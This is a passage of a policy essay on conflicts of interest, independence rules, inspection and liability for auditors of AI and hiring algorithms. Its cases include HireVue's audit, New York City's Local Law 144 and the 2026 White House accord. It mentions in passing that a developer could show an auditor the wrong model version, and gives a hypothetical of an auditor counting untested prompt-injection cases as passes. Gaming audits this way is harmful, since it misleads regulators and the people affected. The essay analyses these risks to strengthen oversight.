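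ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) makes much narrower claims than the press release might suggest. The audit covered HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, not the ones it customises for each employer. ORCAA interviewed people whom the software affected, filled in an ethical matrix and reviewed documents. According to The Markup, ORCAA didn't examine the code or the training data. It also took HireVue's word on data security and on which improvements the company had made.

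HireVue called the audited case "representative". ORCAA, the auditor, had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging case.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and hadn't limited ORCAA's access. She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. HireVue also pointed out that it had released the report and had said in its announcement which case the audit covered. Both points are fair, although Goodman and Trehu note that readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to get the report. O'Neil said she couldn't comment.

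The audit led to at least one useful change. The software was sending some videos to a human reviewer instead of scoring them, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause. According to ORCAA's report, HireVue closed the gap by scoring these answers automatically.

The charge of audit-washing fits HireVue's publicity better than it fits the audit, which was open about its limits. But ORCAA also called the company's decision to seek an audit "evidence that HireVue cares about issues of fairness and bias", a judgement about its client's motives that an audit of software can't establish. According to the press release announcing the results, HireVue and ORCAA would also continue to work together. None of this proves that the fee influenced the findings. A different payer wouldn't have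 made the audit broader unless it had also decided what to examine.

### Other ways to pay

The most obvious alternative is for the deployer to pay. O'Neil tried to persuade large employers to hire her to audit the software they used, since they would be responsible if it discriminated, but they didn't believe they would be. New York's law later put the auditing duty on employers, but Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reported that some vendors, including HireVue, decided to take on the auditing themselves. One audit for many customers saves money, but it again lets the developer choose the auditor. Employers aren't neutral payers either, because a bad result could help rejected applicants sue.

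A common fund, as in Gujarat, keeps the auditor's fee from depending on the findings, but somebody has to collect the money, assign the auditors and set the fees. A flat fee worked for factories that needed similar tests, but audits of AI developers would vary far more in cost. Companies paying into the fund would also have a reason to lobby for cheap audits. There is little experience to draw on, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no existing market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly.

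Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they pay for some of the harm an auditor misses. But they have much less reason to worry about harm they don't pay for. If a policy covers losses of up to $10 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one. The insurer also pays nothing if an applicant never finds out that a biased tool rejected her. An insurer might also accept a superficial audit to win a customer from a competitor.

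Governments can pay auditors from taxes and pass laws that force companies to cooperate, though they don't always do so. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the framework for these reviews was not public. Government auditors may also lose funding or change priorities after an election.

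Academics and journalists don't need a client, so they can investigate companies that would never hire O'Neil. For example, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found racial and gender bias in Amazon's Rekognition software without the company's involvement. But outsiders rarely get logs or internal documents. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes how some companies have used lawsuits and anti-hacking laws to stop them from gathering data. A US federal judge has since ruled, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that merely breaking a website's terms of service isn't a crime under the main anti-hacking law. The ruling protects some researchers from prosecution but doesn't give them more access.

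Unpaid work is also hard to sustain, as the laborious searches for New York's bias audits showed. Unpaid investigators are biased toward finding discrimination, because evidence of it is easier to publish than a clean result. They also depend on public anger to get problems fixed. Raji told The Markup that it is harder to make people angry about an interest-rate algorithm than about face recognition, where they can look at the photographs.

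Changing who pays wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Client-paid audits could still be reliable if auditors had more to lose from a false report than from an angry client. Clients pay for an auditor's opinion because others believe it, so a firm caught lying for one client could lose its other clients too.

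In a simple model, an auditor who fails a client always loses that client, and an auditor caught giving a false pass loses its whole business. Failing a client then costs the auditor that client's share of its income, while a false pass costs, on average, its whole income multiplied by the chance of being caught. A false pass therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is smaller than the client's share of income. If the auditor has 20 equal clients, a chance above 5% is enough to keep it honest, but if it has two, the chance must be above 50%.

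Research on credit ratings fits this model. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

An auditor can also gain from a reputation for leniency. In Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but false reports were still common. Plants chose the auditors. The regulator needed accurate readings but trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. A reputation for accuracy helps an auditor much more when the people who rely on the reports have a say in who gets hired.

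Some paid auditors criticise their clients. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their final report, in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy's reputation among civil rights groups probably mattered more to her than another contract with Facebook. The company still decided what to do about the findings, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors called for.

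Price competition can also weaken the effect of reputation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that firms that audit properly need protection from being undercut by firms that don't. Gujarat's below-cost audits show that this concern is reasonable, although established auditors would benefit from rules that excluded cheaper rivals.

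Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire their own auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Desai's company sells such assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

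An auditor whose only clients were the six companies, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. In the simple model, the auditor would profit from issuing a false pass if the chance of being caught were below about 17%, and few outsiders could check its work. Readers could judge this pressure better if every audit report stated what share of the auditor's income came from the client.

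## What rules and penalties could hold auditors to account?

An auditor who publishes a worthless bias audit in New York City risks very little. The employer must have the hiring tool audited and pays any fines. The auditor might lose future clients, but only if somebody notices that the audit was bad. Financial auditors work under much stricter rules, many of which governments introduced after auditors had approved false accounts. Several of those rules could work for AI auditors too.

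### Independence rules

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, bars auditors from working for the employer or for the vendor that developed or distributes the tool. Auditors also can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, even if they have since moved to another firm. Nor can they have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise no auditor could be paid.

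The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, so in practice the employer decides whether its auditor qualifies. The guidance also lets the vendor commission the audit. It doesn't limit how many years in a row a firm may audit the same tool, or mention fees that depend on the result.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers, among other things, how the company assesses and reduces the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may do these audits for the same company for more than ten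 years in a row.

The second waiting period makes sense because a platform could otherwise reward a favorable report with a consulting contract. But the platform can still award that contract after twelve months, and it still chooses its auditor. The ten-year limit is also very long. Gujarat's limit was three years, and many of its auditors still reported false readings.

ForHumanity, the non-profit that wanted audit rules with yes-or-no answers, trains and certifies individual auditors. It bars a firm from auditing a client the firm helped prepare for the audit, because consultants are unlikely to fail a client for following their advice. But ForHumanity is a private organisation, so it can only punish a dishonest auditor by withdrawing its certification, and the auditor could still sell AI audits without it.

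### Accreditation

An independent auditor may still be incompetent. Accreditation is meant to address this by having a higher body check the certifier. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, while in the United States several compete. Their assessors read a certifier's files, interview its staff and go along on some of its audits. An assessor watching an audit of a hiring tool could ask why the auditor thought records of 40 applicants were enough.

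Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, the person who evaluates a product can't also decide whether to certify it, and the certifier can't sell consultancy to the client. Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for their auditors' knowledge of AI.

Accreditation is usually voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but doesn't issue certificates or prevent unaccredited firms from issuing them. A certificate from an unaccredited firm can look much the same to a customer as one from an accredited firm. To tell them apart, the customer has to find the accreditation body's name on the certificate and then check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm may be accredited only for something else, such as food safety.

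Official approval of an auditor doesn't guarantee a good audit either. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone that wasn't approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier with official status as a notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP knew about the certifier's visits in advance and hid the silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and courts in France and Germany disagreed about whether it owed compensation to women with the implants. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices. An AI developer that knew the date of an audit could similarly show the certifier the wrong version of a model.

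### Published methods and a public archive

If auditors have to publish their methods, outsiders can spot a poor method without seeing the client's secrets. For example, Landed's auditor disclosed that it had invented the applicants, so careful readers could discount the result.

New York could have banned audits of invented applicants by specifying what counts as acceptable data. Its guidance sets no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices", and lets auditors decide when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. An auditor can therefore invent 35,000 applicants, yet the guidance forbids auditors to infer the race or sex of real ones. Guesses based on names are often wrong, which partly justifies the ban, but auditors would learn more about the tool from a careful estimate with a margin of error than from random numbers.

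A public archive would make published methods much more useful and spare researchers a long search through employers' websites. If auditors had to send each report to the city the day they finished it, old reports would remain available and anyone could compare an auditor's work across clients.

The archive should also record unfinished audits. If an employer approaches three auditors and hires the most lenient, readers see only the passing result. Requiring auditors to register each job before starting it would also reveal the two abandoned jobs. An employer may drop an auditor for innocent reasons, such as price, so each entry should include the reason the work stopped.

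The EU's AI Act restricts this kind of shopping, but only for systems that need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. The developer must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell one another about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. Neither rule will help with hiring tools, because developers may assess those tools themselves.

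### The Comptroller's re-check

An archive of audits is of little use unless someone competent reads it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

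The word "potential" matters because nobody has fully investigated the 17, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt also have an interest in the matter because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and was the source of most of the impossible impact ratios above 1.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had an enforcement workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. The department testified that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this.

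The city relied mainly on complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even callers who got through might struggle, because the city's guidance asks for the name and type of the hiring tool, and an applicant is unlikely to know the name if the employer illegally failed to disclose the tool.

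The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very convincing when most test complaints went missing. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track the yearly audits and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, though it may look at some. It also declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody complained about.

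Since then the agency has become much more aggressive in general. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes its first months under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. The agency won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties, plus nearly $1 million in restitution, against an employment agency accused of charging job-seekers illegal fees. It also sued a delivery company and its chief executive personally. None of the cases Gibson Dunn describes involves Local Law 144. But by November, WilmerHale counted algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities, so a first big case may come soon.

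The Comptroller's staff re-examined the paperwork without running any hiring tools, whereas in Gujarat a second team measured the same chimneys again. Reviewing paperwork is a good way to catch a missing table or an auditor with a conflict of interest, but an employer that gave its auditor false data could still pass if the report was in order.

### Inspecting the auditor's files

Financial auditing has a more thorough check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's recent audits and read the working papers, the auditor's record of what it tested and why it was satisfied. They assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion,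 which is separate from whether the client's accounts were right.

In 2024 the inspectors found that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. These figures can't be generalized to all audits, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily false, since an auditor without enough evidence can still be right by luck.

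Inspection has its own weaknesses. The board doesn't name the clients in its reports, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The firms also know roughly what the inspectors look for. Some senior staff at KPMG used former board employees to get confidential lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect, then improved the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and a separate scandal about cheating in training exams.

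An inspector of AI audits would need to see every test the auditor ran, including the ones that failed for technical reasons, with the settings and the hash of the model. The auditor's file should also record what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Suppose an auditor reports that a hospital's AI agent obeyed none of 200 hidden instructions. If the auditor had stopped after 60 because the developer withdrew access, and had counted the other 140 as passes, an inspector could discover this from the file, but a reader of the report couldn't.

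Inspectors have to check enough files to catch bad audits. If a firm has done 50 audits and five are badly flawed, an inspector who picks three at random has about a 28% chance of finding a flawed one, and an inspector who picks ten has about a 69% chance. But an audit firm for leading AI developers may have only two or three clients, so an inspector could read everything. It would be harder to find inspectors who understand the work and don't come from the same few organisations.

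Auditors must also write their notes as they work, because a file put together after a disaster can easily be made to look better. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes this point about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. He calls it a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

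### Arthur Andersen

Congress created the PCAOB after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron had used outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting.

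As regulators began to investigate in October 2001, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies that summer. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions to the jury had been too loose, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

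The Enron case is a problem for the theory that reputation keeps auditors honest. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide income, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from angering Enron. But the Houston partner in charge of the account depended on Enron for his standing in the firm, and Andersen's leaders had let him overrule an internal expert who objected to some of Enron's accounting. An AI audit firm with 20 clients could have the same trouble if each client has its own partner whose pay depends on keeping that client. A penalty on the person who signs the report would target this incentive more precisely.

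The conviction was also for obstructing the investigation into the audit, not for the audit itself. Prosecutors often find obstruction easier to prove, because it's hard to show that an auditor knew the accounts were false. The law that created the PCAOB made it a crime for auditors of listed companies to wilfully destroy their working papers within five years. It also barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

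Destroying a firm is a drastic penalty. When it happened to one of the five large accounting firms, only four were left, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen if they lost another. Leading AI developers have even fewer qualified auditors to choose from, so a government might hesitate to ban an auditor even after a serious failure. Fines or a one-year ban on new clients would be easier to use.

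### Who can sue an auditor?

A client can usually sue an auditor for breach of contract, but the client may be happy with a lenient report. People harmed by a bad AI audit, such as rejected applicants, have no contract with the auditor.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an auditor's certificate that a rubber company was solvent, and lost its money when the company failed. New York's highest court held that the auditor could be liable to the lender for fraud but not for negligence. Judge Cardozo feared exposing accountants to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts in some other states have since been more willing to protect people who the auditor knew would rely on its work. A rejected applicant would still have a hard case, because she probably never read the report, and she would have to show that a better audit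 would have changed the decision.

Regulators can sometimes act when individuals can't. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals for websites and promised to recheck every holder each year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per missed check. That may well be cheaper than doing the checks, so the main punishment was the publicity. Still, the case shows that regulators can use existing consumer law against a certifier that makes false claims about its own work.

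### Would strict liability drive away good auditors?

Negligence rules make an auditor pay damages only if it was careless. Under *strict liability*, it would have to pay whenever a system it had approved caused the kind of harm it was supposed to look for, even if it had been careful. Victims would not have to prove what the auditor did wrong.

Suppose an audit fee is $500,000 and a missed serious flaw causes $50 million of harm. A careful auditor misses such a flaw in 2% of audits and a careless one in 10%. Careful work costs an extra $200,000. The careful firm is large and can pay a claim in full, while the careless one has only $1 million in assets and would go bankrupt. The table shows what each would pay per audit on average, assuming courts can always tell which was careless.

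| Liability rule | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Strict liability** | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| **Negligence, with compulsory insurance for $5 million** | $0 | $500,000 |
| **Strict liability up to $5 million, with compulsory insurance** | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Unlimited strict liability would cost the careful firm twice its fee. The firm would have to triple its price or leave the market, while the careless firm could carry on almost as before. Strict liability could therefore deter competent auditors and might leave mostly those with little to lose. Ordinary negligence rules don't work very well here either, because the careless firm saves $200,000 by skimping on the work and later pays only $100,000 for doing so.

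Compulsory insurance fixes most of this. Under both rules that include it, careless work costs more than it saves. This works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart, since otherwise it will charge them the same premium. Inspection reports could help insurers a lot with this, but there are none.

If auditors carry insurance, negligence seems the better rule for bias audits, because a court can easily check whether the auditor used the employer's real data and the right formula. It works less well for safety audits of large models, which have few settled standards, so nobody can say with much confidence what a careful auditor would have done. Under limited strict liability, a court would not have to decide that. The limit would leave most of a $50 million loss unpaid by the auditor, but the developer built the system and should pay most of it anyway.

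Both ideas have precedents. The EU's AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and Germany caps the damages a company's financial auditor owes for ordinary negligence.

Some lawmakers have considered using audits to reduce the developer's liability instead. As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Supporters of this approach often call such bodies *independent verification organisations*. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury its AI had caused.

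The defence would give developers a strong reason to get audited, which most of them now lack. It would also make a lenient certificate very valuable, and developers could choose which approved certifier to use. The state could withdraw its approval from a bad certifier, but probably only after people had been hurt, and the certificate might then block their claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". If a state adopted such a scheme, it would be safer to make the certificate one piece of evidence for a jury to weigh, and to make the certifier pay part of the damages if it had been careless.

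### The White House accord

The largest American AI developers are about to hire auditors with hardly any of these rules in place. In the accord of 29 September 2026, the six companies also promised internal controls on their models and a board committee to review the findings. The White House announced no way to enforce the promises, and Trump called them "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

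The companies agreed on dates in December. Besides hiring an auditor by the end of the year, each will form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

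A company could therefore hire its auditor on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later. An audit at even the second of the four AI Assurance Levels takes at least several months, so the committee would have no completed audit of that depth to review. The auditor's task is also vague. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the job is "to monitor model safety", which could mean little more than receiving a monthly report.

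There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary audits under the accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start". The companies went from a promise to a hiring deadline in about three months, while Congress has not passed a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI had already been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. Detailed rules could also commit auditors to the wrong method, as New York's law did by giving them a formula that many employers can satisfy with pooled or invented data. Voluntary audits would let companies and auditors find out which tests work before any become compulsory.

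The argument is stronger for audit methods than for conflicts of interest, because experiments with AI audits aren't needed to show that a firm shouldn't assess controls it helped to design.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their other business with the company they assess, and independent review of the quality of their work. These rules would probably benefit her own company and the auditor who asked for rules in Federal News Network. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but a qualification rule written by accounting and security firms might exclude a small laboratory that is better at testing models.

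Critics who don't sell audits have also objected. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, argues that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Khanna (2026), who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, alleged that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated the pledge himself. He complained that it had no penalties and no timeline, and pointed out that airlines can't certify their own planes. The December dates partly address the lack of a timeline, but there are still no penalties.

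The accord may have slightly more legal force than it seems. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised that it had been audited, or misrepresented the result, could face a case like TRUSTe's. But Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The six companies could meet several of the critics' demands without waiting for a law. Each could publish its contract with the auditor, leaving out only genuine trade secrets. Readers would then know what the auditor had agreed to examine, when the report was due, what other work the auditor did for the company, and whether the company could stop it from publishing the report.
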